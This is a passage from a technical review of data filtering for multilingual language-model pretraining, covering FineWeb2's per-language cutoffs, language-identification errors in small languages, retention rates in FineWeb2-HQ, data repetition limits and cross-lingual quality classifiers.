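This choice changes what Quantile does. If developers compute the cutoffs on web pages, each filter removes the same share of every language as it does of English. If they compute them on Wikipedia, they assume that German and English articles, for example, are about equally clean, so that any difference in word length comes from the language. When they then apply these cutoffs to the web, a language with worse pages can lose a larger share of them.

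Penedo and colleagues trained 207 models for this comparison, on 29 billion tokens each. In every language they ranked the methods by benchmark score, then averaged the ranks over the nine languages, so lower is better:

| Method and reference text | FineWeb quality | Gopher quality | Gopher repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| English | excluded | excluded | 4.22 |
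| MeanStd, web | 5.22 | excluded | **2.22** |
| MeanStd, Wikipedia | 5.00 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| MedianRatio, web | 4.00 | 3.89 | excluded |
| MedianRatio, Wikipedia | 3.89 | 4.22 | excluded |
| Quantile, web | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, Wikipedia | 3.56 | **3.22** | 4.00 |
| 10Tail, web | excluded | 5.22 | 3.33 |
| 10Tail, Wikipedia | **3.00** | 4.44 | excluded |

They excluded a combination if a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the data in at least one language, or removed nothing. This test required no training runs, and the English values failed it in two of the three groups. That is a strong argument against using them everywhere.

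FineWeb2 uses the winner in each group: 10Tail on Wikipedia for FineWeb quality, Quantile on Wikipedia for Gopher quality, and MeanStd on web pages for Gopher repetition. If all the methods were equally good, an average rank over nine languages would typically vary by about 0.7 by chance. Filtering clearly beat not filtering, which came last in every group, and MeanStd's 2.22 is also hard to attribute to chance. But the gap between 3.00 and 3.56 in the FineWeb quality group could easily be chance, and ranks don't show how much better the winning models were. Quantile did better with Wikipedia than with web pages in all three groups, as one would expect if web quality differs between languages, though the differences are again small.

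The only comparison between global and adapted values within the same pipeline is for the repetition rules. The English values removed 26.4% of the data on average, and MeanStd removed 25.6%. MeanStd therefore ranked better because it removed different pages.

Penedo and colleagues report detailed results for six languages from longer runs of 350 billion tokens. Adding the chosen filters raised the average score in all six, with gains ranging from 0.9 points in Thai to 3.9 in French. These runs compare filtering with no filtering, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the cutoffs.

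### Fifty words in every language

Some of FineWeb2's rules have the same cutoff in every language. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, at most one symbol for every ten words, and at least two stop words (very common words like "the"). No more than 90% of its lines may be bullet points, no more than 30% may end in an ellipsis, and duplicate lines may contain no more than 10% of its characters.

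A 50-word minimum requires more content in some languages than in others. Turkish, for example, needs only one word, *evlerimizde*, for "in our houses". A short notice might have 60 words in English and 40 in Turkish, so the rule would keep the English version and drop the Turkish one, although the content is identical. The word count acts as a score here, with an offset between the two languages.

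The count also depends on what the software treats as a word. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so FineWeb2 uses separate word-splitting tools for them. Many smaller languages have no such tool, so Penedo and colleagues used one from a related language, such as the Italian tool for Sicilian and Neapolitan. They adapted how the filter counts words but kept its minimum of 50.

A length rule can remove far more documents than a language cutoff. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) required at least 50 words per document, which removed 102,320 pages, or 8.65% of a small corpus. A language confidence cutoff of 0.5 then removed only 0.21% of the rest. Much of the data came from HPLT, which had already filtered by language, so the cutoff had little left to remove.

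### How a small language fills up with a bigger one's text

For a rare language, even a very accurate classifier can produce a corpus that is mostly in some other language. Penedo and colleagues take a formula for this from Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*:

precision = (x · recall) / (x · recall + (1 − x) · fpr)

Precision is the share of pages labeled as a language that are in that language, and x is the language's share of the crawl. Recall is the share of the language's pages that the classifier labels correctly, and fpr, the false positive rate, is the share of all other pages that it wrongly labels as that language.

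Suppose a crawl has 10 billion pages, of which 100,000 are in some small language. A classifier finds 95% of them and wrongly labels one in a thousand of the other pages as that language. It collects 95,000 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so its precision is 0.9%. On a test set where half the pages are in the language, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%. For a language that makes up a tenth of the crawl, it would be 99.1%.

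If a stricter cutoff lowers recall to 60% and the false positive rate to one in 100,000, the corpus has 60,000 correct pages and 100,000 wrong ones. Precision rises to 37.5%, but the corpus loses more than a third of the correct pages that the classifier had found.

Language identifiers tend to assign lower confidence to languages with a close relative, which is a reason to lower the cutoffs for those languages. But if the relative has far more pages, a lower cutoff lets in a great many of them. FineWeb2's formula accounts for the lower confidence but not for this contamination, because nothing in it depends on how rare the language is.

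Caswell and colleagues trained language identification classifiers for up to 1,629 languages, and their quality on held-out test sets was similar across languages. But when people checked the resulting web corpora, accuracy was only around 5% for many of the lower-resource languages.

FineWeb2 had an extreme case in Dagbani, a Niger–Congo language with about a million native speakers and very little text online. After language filtering, the Dagbani corpus was 2 terabytes, larger than the finished German corpus, and most of it was English and German. The stop-word rule should have removed these pages but removed very little, because the list of Dagbani stop words included many English words. Penedo and colleagues had compiled the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where many articles are in English and have not yet been translated.

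The Wikipedias were cleaned by removing reference sections, articles in the wrong script, and articles that the classifier labelled English with more than 70% confidence. With a new stop-word list, the same cutoff of two stop words removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. Rules that adapt to each language depend on the quality of the text they adapt to, which is often poor for small languages.

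Because many other small corpora had similar problems, Penedo and colleagues added a filter based on word lists. A word's affinity to a language is its count in that language's reference text divided by its count in the reference texts of all languages. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the language's list, and the filter removes pages that contain none of them. Penedo and colleagues applied it to the languages in which more than 10% of pages contained no listed word, which were about a third of 1,900 languages.

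Affinity uses raw counts, which puts languages with little reference text at a disadvantage. If two languages use a word at the same rate but one has ten times as much reference text, the word's affinity to the language with less text is only 9%. Lists for small languages with close relatives may therefore be short. The list for Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, was so short that the filter removed good pages. Penedo and colleagues rescued pages whose web addresses contained clues such as "naija", "pidgin" or ".ng".

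To test the filter, native speakers of three languages labelled 2,000 random documents per language. Only 42 (2.1%) of the documents tagged as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were really in Gilaki. The filter kept 40 of them and about 107 wrong ones, which raised precision to 27.2%. In Bavarian, precision rose from 69.5% to 94.9%, and the filter kept 98% of the correct documents. In Moroccan Arabic, precision rose only from 1.8% to 4.1%, and the filter removed 4 of the 35 correct documents.

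The filter worked well for Bavarian, but most of the documents it kept for Gilaki, and almost all of those it kept for Moroccan Arabic, were mislabelled. The finished dataset has about 2.4 million documents labelled Moroccan Arabic. If the audit is representative, fewer than 100,000 of them are in that language. Penedo and colleagues attribute the errors to GlotLID's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly. They add that requiring more than one listed word would raise precision but could lower recall, and that someone would have to tune the number by hand.

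Speakers don't always agree on these labels either. In the *CommonLID* data, annotators disagreed on the labels for 2,043 lines, and in 1,218 of them both labels were kinds of Arabic. Some of the errors in the Moroccan corpus may be disagreements of this sort, but probably not all of them, since the errors cover 96% of the documents.

Corpora with a global cutoff, such as HPLT, have the same problem with closely related languages. In most of the languages that Burchell and colleagues inspected, at most about 3% of the documents were in the wrong language, but the share was 31% in Asturian, 11% in Scottish Gaelic and 7% in Norwegian Nynorsk. Oepen and colleagues estimate that 66% to 75% of the Bosnian documents in the next HPLT release are in another language, mostly Serbian. FineWeb2 may have a similar problem, since it has 21 million documents labelled Bosnian and only 6 million labelled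 Croatian, although Croatian has more speakers.

### Percentiles, thirds and fixed rules

Earlier corpora adapted their rules in simpler ways or not at all. In *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied percentile cutoffs to twelve measures, including word count, repetition, perplexity and language confidence, in each of 167 languages. The filter removes pages below the 10th percentile on measures where high values are good, and above the 90th where low values are good. They also tried cutoffs of 5%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and judged 10% best after examining a sample of languages.

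They preferred percentiles to hand tuning partly because the speakers who set the cutoffs for *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* saw only a few thousand documents per language. Some of the speakers' cutoffs were almost outside the range of values in the full data, so those filters removed almost nothing. Percentiles of the full data can't fail in that way, but they remove a tenth of the pages on each measure whether a language's pages are clean or noisy.

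In FineWeb2's Swahili results, removing the 10% of pages with the lowest language confidence gave a score of 8.7%, no better than removing none. The score improved only when the filter removed half of the pages or more.

Removing 10% of a language's pages on each of twelve measures doesn't fix the total share removed. Only 28% of pages would survive all twelve if the measures flagged pages independently (0.9 to the power of 12), while 90% would survive if they all flagged the same pages. Real languages fall in between, and a language loses more text when the measures overlap less.

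Wenzek and colleagues split each language into thirds by perplexity and kept all three, because they thought that even the worst third could be useful for some purposes. To test how well the split separates good text from bad, they trained word representations on each third and evaluated them on analogy questions. In English, accuracy was 77.9% with the best third and 62.0% with the worst. In Polish, it was 65.3% and 59.9%. The split seems to have sorted English pages much more sharply than Polish ones, so discarding the worst third would probably have improved the Polish data less.

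HPLT applies its fixed minimum of 500 characters even to Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where 500 characters hold far more content than in English. Oepen and colleagues tested the rule-based quality score in Spanish by training models on the highest-scoring documents, the lowest-scoring ones and a random sample. The model trained on the lowest-scoring documents was clearly worse, but the highest-scoring documents gave no clear improvement over the random sample, possibly because they were less varied. French showed a similar pattern. For these two languages, at least, removing the worst pages seems more important than setting a high cutoff.

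A corpus can also come with language labels and no cutoff. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of text from German academic websites, gives every document its most likely label, however low the confidence, and removes nothing on that basis. Some of the labels are doubtful. Documents labelled Latin make up 0.3% of the web pages but 4.3% of their tokens, and pages full of formulas or badly extracted text can get unusual labels. But anyone who reads the language can still choose a cutoff later. FineWeb2 and HPLT also allow some of this choice by including versions of their data from before the rule-based filters.

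### Do adapted cutoffs make a better corpus?

Penedo and colleagues compared models trained on FineWeb2 with models trained on earlier multilingual corpora, in the nine languages used for tuning and in five new ones. FineWeb2 produced the best model in 11 of the 14 languages, including Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese among the new ones. In German, the average score was 17.1% for HPLT's second release and 17.0% for FineWeb2, which is a tie. In Indonesian, HPLT scored 22.4% and FineWeb2 20.3%. The published standard deviations of the Indonesian tasks suggest noise of about 0.4 points in each average if the tasks' errors are independent, so HPLT's lead there is probably real.

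In some languages, a model trained on a corpus that experts built for that language alone did better than one trained on FineWeb2. The automatic cutoffs evidently don't match everything that people who know a language can do.

The comparison shows that a pipeline with automatic cutoffs can carry over to languages nobody tuned it for, but it can't show that the cutoffs were the reason, because the corpora also differ in their crawls, text extraction, language classifiers and removal of duplicates. FineWeb2 repeats some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained and how often the filters rejected pages with that many copies. In the longer runs, this step alone added 1.0 to 1.8 points in the six languages with detailed results.

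Japanese is the most suggestive case. HPLT scored 13.6%, against 21.8% for FineWeb2 and 16.1% for Common Crawl pages filtered only by language identification, so the HPLT pipeline seems to have made the Japanese data worse. Its fixed rules may be part of the cause. Burchell and colleagues also suspect a bias toward European languages, because their tools for splitting text into sentences and words support other languages less well.

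Oepen and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. They trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of four corpora, and could draw conclusions in seven languages: Catalan, Czech, Finnish, French, Norwegian, Spanish and Ukrainian. MADLAD-400, an older and smaller corpus from Google, came first, the third release of HPLT came second, and FineWeb2 tied for third with the second release of HPLT. All seven languages are European and put spaces between words. Fixed rules probably do the least damage in such languages, so there was less to gain from adapting the cutoffs.

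## Keeping a chosen share of each language

FineWeb2's rules remove broken and repetitive pages, but they don't rank the pages that pass. Messmer and colleagues score every document in a language with that language's own classifier, sort the documents by score, and keep the highest-scoring ones up to a chosen percentage. The resulting dataset, FineWeb2-HQ, covers 20 languages.

### Training a classifier for each language

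The classifiers' positive examples come from five collections:

- **MMLU**: 14,000 multiple-choice questions, which professional translators put into 14 languages
- **Include**: 23,000 questions from exams in 44 languages
- **OpenAssistant**: 14,000 conversations with an assistant in 28 languages
- **Aya Dataset**: 202,000 prompts and answers by human annotators in 65 languages
- **Aya Collection**: 514 million prompts and answers generated from templates in 101 languages

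Messmer and colleagues used all of the small collections and a random sample of the Aya Collection as positive examples. They used random FineWeb2 pages as negative examples because they assumed that most web pages are neither well structured nor rich in knowledge.

XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that supports 100 languages, turns the start of each document into a list of 768 numbers (an embedding). A small network with one hidden layer of 256 units then turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. This network has about 200,000 parameters, so it trains in minutes on an ordinary processor. Computing the embeddings for all 20 languages took about 4,000 GPU-hours. In a sample of English pages, an encyclopedia entry about a county in Iran scored highest, and adverts for personalised wedding gifts scored lowest.

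Scores from classifiers for different languages are not on the same scale. The positive examples differ between languages. The German questions in Include, for instance, mostly come from driving-licence tests. The negative examples come from each language's own web, so the same page would probably score lower in a language with better web pages. A global cutoff would therefore make little sense, but keeping a percentage of each language works without a common scale.

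The percentage also determines the lowest score the filter accepts. When Turki and colleagues ran this pipeline on French, the top 10% included pages with scores as low as 0.045. A page with a score of 0.67 ranked about 6 millionth out of more than 332 million, and one with 0.13 ranked about 19 millionth. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore keep between about 2% and 6% of French pages. More than 40% of the pages in the top 10% score below 0.13, so the classifier rates them as much more like random web pages than like the positive examples.

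### Where 10%, 56% and 65% come from

For the five languages in their main experiments, Messmer and colleagues took the figure of 10% from DCLM, an English dataset, and raised it only where it would have left less than their target of about 70 billion tokens. Dividing 70 billion by the size of each language's text shows where the target mattered:

| Language | Tokens before filtering | Rate that leaves 70 billion | Rate used | Tokens kept |
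|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,597 billion | 4.4% | 10% | 150 billion |
| German | 973 billion | 7.2% | 10% | 119 billion |
| French | 730 billion | 9.6% | 10% | 89 billion |
| Arabic | 127 billion | 55% | 56% | 78 billion |
| Danish | 108 billion | 65% | 65% | 71 billion |

The target determined the rates only in Arabic and Danish. In Chinese, the filter could have been more than twice as strict.

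The released dataset keeps 10% of the data in each of its 20 languages, including Arabic and Danish. The published results for those two languages therefore come from a much looser filter than the one used for the release.

FineWeb2-HQ has 55 million documents in Russian and 4 million in Vietnamese, which has the fewest of the dataset's languages. Keeping the same share of a language with a hundredth as many pages as Vietnamese would leave only 40,000 documents, which is why Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages.

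### What the filter gained

Messmer and colleagues compared filters by training models with a billion parameters on 70 billion and 119 billion tokens of a single language, then ranking them on each benchmark. The classifier described above had the best average rank, 4.35. The same network without the Aya Collection averaged 6.11, a simpler word-based classifier 7.17, and unfiltered FineWeb2 8.72. In Chinese, German and French, the model trained on filtered text needed about 20 billion tokens to match the unfiltered model's result at 119 billion.

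They report smaller gains in the lower-resource languages, where the filter removed less. The average ranks agree, but a plain average of the published benchmark scores is less clear:

| Language | Share kept | Average rank, unfiltered | Average rank, filtered | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 points |
| French | 10% | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 points |
| German | 10% | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 points |
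| Arabic | 56% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 points |
| Danish | 65% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 points |

The ranks are out of seven methods, or four in Danish, after 119 billion tokens. By this measure, German gained no more than Arabic or Danish. The Danish figures rest on only three benchmarks, and a cruder filter, which compares each page's embedding with those of the positive examples, scored highest on all three. A filter that keeps 65% of the pages also changes the data much less than one that keeps 10%, so it would probably help less even if both classifiers were equally good. Messmer and colleagues didn't test any language at both a strict and a loose rate, so their results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the rate.

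The benchmarks also resemble the positive examples, and MMLU appears in both. When Messmer and colleagues removed French documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a test, the filtered model did about as well as before, so leaked questions don't explain the gains. But a filter that looks for text like exam questions will probably help most on exams.

They tested keeping 10%, 15% and 20% of the data in Chinese, German and French. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 8.85, 9.44 and 11.97, against 18.55 with no filter. With a classifier trained without the Aya Collection, the order was reversed, and 20% did slightly better than 10%. The best rate therefore seems to depend on the classifier as well as the language. The gap between 10% and 15% is small for an experiment with one training run per setting, and they didn't try anything stricter than 10%.

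### Looser and stricter rates in four languages

Turki and colleagues argue that developers should tune the retention rate separately for each language. They trained billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens from pages that one multilingual classifier selected (see the next section). They also retrained the single-language classifiers on a different random sample of examples, which shows roughly how much a score can move by chance.

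| Language | Rates compared | Average scores | Difference | Shift from a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% and 15% | 40.64% and 42.09% | +1.45 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 10% and 15% | 38.55% and 38.97% | +0.42 | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 10% and 15% | 42.36% and 42.11% | −0.25 | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 56% and 10% | 37.58% and 37.00% | −0.58 | 0.26 |

Only the French result favours 15% by more than the chance shift, and it is weaker than it looks because two of the eight benchmarks account for three quarters of the gain. On Include, the model answered 21 more of 419 questions correctly, and on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it answered three more of 83. The Spanish difference could easily be noise, and the Chinese result was slightly worse at 15%. The best rate plausibly differs between languages, but four languages with one run per setting are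 not enough to establish the best rate for each.

For Arabic, Turki and colleagues also tested stricter rates, using a classifier trained only on Arabic and built like those behind FineWeb2-HQ. A model trained on 56% of the pages scored 37.1%, compared with 36.5% for 20% of the pages repeated five times and 36.6% for 10% repeated ten times. A model trained on unfiltered Arabic also scored 37.1%.

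The strict filter, which keeps 10% of pages, did about half a point worse than no filter, and the released Arabic files use the same rate. A developer who trained on those files alone for 100 billion tokens could well get a worse model than with plain FineWeb2. But the experiment changes the strictness and the amount of repetition together. A run of about 13 billion tokens, roughly one pass over the top tenth, would show whether those pages are better text when the model sees them only once.

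### The lowest rate a token budget allows

Developers can calculate how strict a filter can be before it forces too much repetition. Let U be the number of tokens a language has before filtering, T the number that training will draw from it, and R the largest acceptable number of passes over the same text. A filter that keeps a share r leaves rU tokens, which can supply at most R × rU tokens of training. The lowest usable rate is therefore

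r = T / (R × U)

If r comes out above 1, no filter can meet the target, because even the unfiltered text is too small.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) sets R at 4, citing earlier work that found diminishing returns after four passes. In its example, keeping the top 10% of a pool of 72 billion tokens leaves 7.2 billion, which gives 28.8 billion training tokens over four passes.

The same calculation gives very different limits for different languages when the total is the 119 billion tokens of Messmer and colleagues' longer runs. The last row is for an invented language with 2 billion tokens.

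| Language | Lowest rate, one pass | Lowest rate, four passes | Passes needed if the filter keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Arabic | 94% | 23% | 9.4 |
| Danish | impossible | 28% | 11 |
| Invented | impossible | impossible | 595 |

The developers have to lower the target for the invented language. Four passes over all its text supply 8 billion tokens. If they lower the target to 4 billion, they can discard half of the pages and stay within four passes. A filter that keeps 10% would leave 0.2 billion tokens, and the model would have to train on each page 20 times to reach 4 billion.

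These rates are shares of tokens, while filters usually keep a share of documents. In Messmer and colleagues' data, the top 56% of Arabic documents contained 61% of the tokens, because the classifier scored longer documents higher. U should also count only distinct text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) notes that FineWeb2-HQ restores up to eight copies of common high-quality documents after removing duplicates, so one pass over the files can include several passes over some pages.

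### How many repeats are too many

Four passes is a rule of thumb, and the real limit varies with the model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that a repeated token is worth half as much as a new one after four to five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed amount of text, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

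This makes it risky to choose a rate with a small model and reuse it for a large one. All the retention tests above used models with a billion parameters. A much larger model would probably tolerate less repetition of the same small Danish or Arabic corpus, and so need a looser filter. However, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* leaves mixtures whose sources repeat at different rates to later work, and most multilingual corpora are such mixtures. Four and ten are therefore rough limits at best for a language that makes up 1% of training.

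Repeating good text a few times can still be better than a single pass over ordinary text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, and 3.6 passes over a selected 28 billion tokens gave better results than one pass over random pages. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that if a strict filter leaves too few distinct tokens, repeating the filtered English dataset can do worse than one pass over the looser dataset it came from. The Arabic results, with five and ten passes, fit that pattern.

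### Retention rates and sampling weights

A language's share of training depends on how much of its text the filter keeps and how often developers sample that text. If a language makes up a share w of a training run of N tokens, the model makes wN / (rU) passes over its kept text, where rU is the number of tokens in that text.

Under natural sampling, each language's weight is proportional to the amount of text it has left. The equal-share rule then leaves the language mix as it was, because it shrinks every language by the same factor. Looser rates in small languages change the mix, as does sampling with the exponent of 0.3 that Xue and colleagues used for mT5. For the five languages in Messmer and colleagues' experiments, the shares of training would be:

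| Language | 10% of each, natural sampling | Rates of 10%, 56% and 65%, natural sampling | 10% of each, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| German | 27.5% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| French | 20.7% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| Arabic | 3.6% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Danish | 3.1% | 14.0% | 12.5% |

Danish has similar shares in the last two columns, but its text is repeated much more under the strict filter. In a run of 595 billion tokens, the model would see the Danish text about 1.2 times with the looser filter and about 6.9 times with the strict filter and the exponent. Developers who want to give a small language more weight should therefore loosen its filter before they sample it more often, unless the extra pages are very poor.

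The exponent also determines how a stricter filter changes a language's share of training and the number of passes over its data. Suppose the developers halve the retention rate in one small language. Under natural sampling, its share roughly halves and the number of passes stays about the same. With an exponent of 0.3, the share falls by about 19% and the number of passes rises by about 62%. If the developers have fixed the share in advance, the number of passes doubles.

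Messmer and colleagues gave each language an equal share, 119 billion tokens, when they trained one model on all five languages. Because they had kept 65% of the Danish documents, they needed only about 1.7 passes over the Danish text to reach that amount. The multilingual model trained on filtered text did better than the single-language models in every language except Chinese, even though it had seen the same amount of text in each language as they had. With unfiltered French, adding the other languages made the results slightly worse.

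*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of Apertus, which uses a new version of FineWeb2-HQ. This version keeps the top 10% of documents in each of the 100 languages with the most text, and a random 10% in the others. Keeping the same share of each language roughly preserves the proportions among the non-English languages. The developers set the balance with English directly, by choosing a weight for each dataset. FineWeb2-HQ supplies 20.1% of the text-only tokens in the first two stages of training and 14.4% in the third, while the largest English dataset supplies 47.5% and then 20.5%.

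Keeping a random 10% of the pages in the languages with the least text holds the proportions steady, but it discards nine tenths of that text without improving what is left. Keeping all of those pages and sampling each one a tenth as often would give the same proportions. It would also expose the model to more distinct pages if training went over the data more than once.

### The case for and against equal shares

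Keeping the same share of documents in each language is easy and, as the invented languages A and B showed, robust to a constant offset in a language's scores. But it preserves the language mix only approximately, because the kept documents can hold a different share of each language's tokens. In Messmer and colleagues' data, the top 10% of documents contained about 12% of the French tokens but only 9% of the Chinese ones, so French gained about 30% relative to Chinese. Developers who want exact proportions can keep an equal share of tokens instead.

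Some evidence suggests that equal shares do no obvious harm in a much larger set of languages. Sabolčec and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters on another 63 billion tokens in all the available languages. Its average benchmark score was 52.9% with unfiltered text, 53.0% with FineWeb2-HQ's 20 filtered languages and unfiltered text in the rest, and 53.4% with the top 10% of every language. However, the last two datasets also used different classifiers, and an average over benchmarks can hide losses in small languages that have few tests.

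The main objection, as language C illustrated, is that the rule assumes every language's web has the same proportion of good text. If 40% of the pages are good in one language and 3% in another, then even with a perfect classifier, keeping the top 10% of each language's pages discards three quarters of the good pages in the first language. In the second, 70% of the pages kept are bad.

Differences this large seem to occur. In most of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If half of a language's pages were decent encyclopedia articles, keeping only the top 10% of pages would discard at least four fifths of those articles. In the FineWeb2 audit, however, only about 4% of the documents labelled Moroccan Arabic were in that language. Even if a classifier ranked all of them first, most of the top 10% would still not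 be Moroccan Arabic.

Scarcity and quality are separate reasons to depart from 10%, and they can conflict. The Moroccan corpus is small, which favours a looser filter, and mostly mislabelled, which favours a stricter one. Messmer and colleagues' rates of 56% and 65% are based only on scarcity. To account for quality too, developers would need speakers of the language to label pages near the cutoff. They could then loosen the filter if the pages just below it are still good.

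## Using one classifier for many languages

FineWeb2-HQ uses a separate classifier for each language. Their scores have no common scale, so they can't share a cutoff. A single classifier for all languages removes that obstacle, but whether its scores can share one cutoff still depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

A classifier ranks well if better pages get higher scores than worse pages in the same language. It has a common level if equivalent pages get the same score in every language. Suppose five German pages, from best to worst, score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their Basque translations score 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The classifier ranks the pages perfectly in both languages, so keeping the top 40% in each language keeps the same two pages. But a global cutoff of 2 keeps three German pages and only one Basque page.

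Most evaluations of these classifiers report the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree in order, regardless of how large the scores are. For the German and Basque scores it is 1, the highest possible value. A high Spearman correlation is therefore a good reason to trust a percentage cutoff, but not a global one.

### From Nordic languages to French

Turki and colleagues tested how well a classifier ranks pages in a language missing from its training examples. They trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, used it to score French web pages, and compared its scores with those of a classifier trained on French. The Spearman correlation was 0.88. Kendall's correlation was 0.70, which means the two classifiers put about 85% of all pairs of pages in the same order.

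The two classifiers agree less at the top of the ranking, which is the part a filter uses. If the two rankings were related as in a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.88 would mean that about two thirds of the pages in one classifier's top tenth were also in the other's.

The score levels also differed, with the top tenth of French pages beginning at 0.045 with the French classifier and at 0.027 with the Nordic one. A cutoff of 0.5 would have been far too strict with either classifier. A page that scored 0.35 with the Nordic classifier ranked about 8.3 millionth out of some 332 million, so less than 2.5% of French pages would have passed at 0.5. These figures show that scores can change level while the ranking stays much the same. They come from two classifiers on one language, though, so they don't measure how much one classifier's scores shift between languages, which is the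 offset that a global cutoff would face.

The Nordic classifier also had help with French from XLM-RoBERTa, the language model it is built on. XLM-RoBERTa had trained on French, and it gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings in different languages. The small network on top was trained only on Nordic examples.

Turki and colleagues repeated the comparison for other language families. They used two sets of good examples: the collections behind FineWeb2-HQ, and an extended set with more chats, synthetic instructions and text based on Wikipedia. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the French classifier.

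| Training languages | Original examples | Extended examples |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Uralic | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Nordic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germanic | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Romance, without French | not reported | 0.71 |

The classifier trained on Romance languages without French agreed less with the French classifier than the Nordic one did. Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned features of Spanish and Italian grammar that mislead it in French. But they trained it on the extended examples, and even the classifier that included French reached only 0.78 with those. More than half of the drop from 0.89 to 0.71 therefore came with the change of examples. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers with human ratings and found that training on related languages consistently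 helped, which also makes the grammar explanation less likely.

To see what the rankings were worth, Turki and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on each classifier's French selection:

| Filter for French pages | Average score | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 3.50 |
| French classifier | 40.9% | 2.12 |
| Romance classifier, without French | 40.6% | 2.12 |
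| Nordic classifier | 41.5% | 2.25 |

The Nordic classifier beats the French one by 0.6 points, but the French result shifted by 0.8 points with a new sample of training examples, and about three quarters of the Nordic lead comes from one benchmark. The three classifiers therefore probably do about equally well. This is a little surprising for the Romance classifier, because a correlation of 0.71 would mean that only about half of the pages in its top tenth are also in the French classifier's top tenth. Two quite different selections of French pages can apparently be equally useful for training.

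A classifier trained on all the available languages at once also performed well compared with the single-language classifiers. At the same retention rates, it raised the average from 37.5% to 38.6% in Spanish, from 41.9% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 37.1% to 37.6% in Arabic, and lowered it from 40.9% to 40.6% in French. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sharing a classifier does harm in these four languages.

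The classifiers' good examples contain Wikipedia markup and instruction templates that look alike in every language, and Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network detects quality or this kind of formatting. The pages that moved furthest between rankings suggest that it detects some of both. The Nordic classifier ranked a shop page with an empty basket near the bottom, although the French classifier had given it 0.67. It also raised the rank of a page about a Paris square, which covered the square's history and botany after a table of opening hours. The Romance classifier without French moved a page of psalms from the bottom of the ranking into the top 83,000, and moved a competent report on an athletics championship far down. A single page is weak evidence of a bias toward scripture, but such a bias would matter most in small languages, where Bible text can fill much of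 the corpus.

Fluent nonsense is a more direct test. The French classifier gave a score of 0.996 to a page of correct French words that made no sense together, and the multilingual classifier gave it 0.02. When Turki and colleagues generated 10,000 samples of such text, the multilingual classifier's advantage was much smaller in Spanish and disappeared in Chinese. So a shared classifier may score the same fault differently in different languages, and a correction based on well-written pages wouldn't reveal this.

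### Carrying English scores over to a hundred languages

Sabolčec and colleagues started from two existing English classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's. The DCLM classifier estimates the probability that a text resembles instructions and explanations. They took a random 0.1% of the FineWeb2 text in the 100 languages with the most data and used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to translate it into English. This produced about 5 million documents and took 750 GPU-hours. They instructed the model to preserve formatting, style and even mistakes, because a translation that improved bad writing would score too high.

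The English classifiers then scored the translations. Sabolčec and colleagues trained a small network to predict each score from an embedding of the original page, adding about a million English pages to the training set. Without translating a Turkish page, for example, the finished classifier estimates the score that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have given an English version.

This design aims to make scores comparable across languages as well as to rank pages well, because every label comes from the same English scale. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers*, by contrast, a page's label indicates only whether it came from the collections of good examples or from the web.

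Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of the data in each language and compared the results at three model sizes. They trained the smallest model from scratch on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages, and continued training two larger, partly trained models on 50 billion and 63 billion tokens.

| Selection | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5% | 44.0% | 52.9% |
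| FineWeb2-HQ's separate classifiers | 40.9% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| Turki and colleagues' shared classifier | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.4% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | 41.4% | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.9% | 45.3% | 53.4% |

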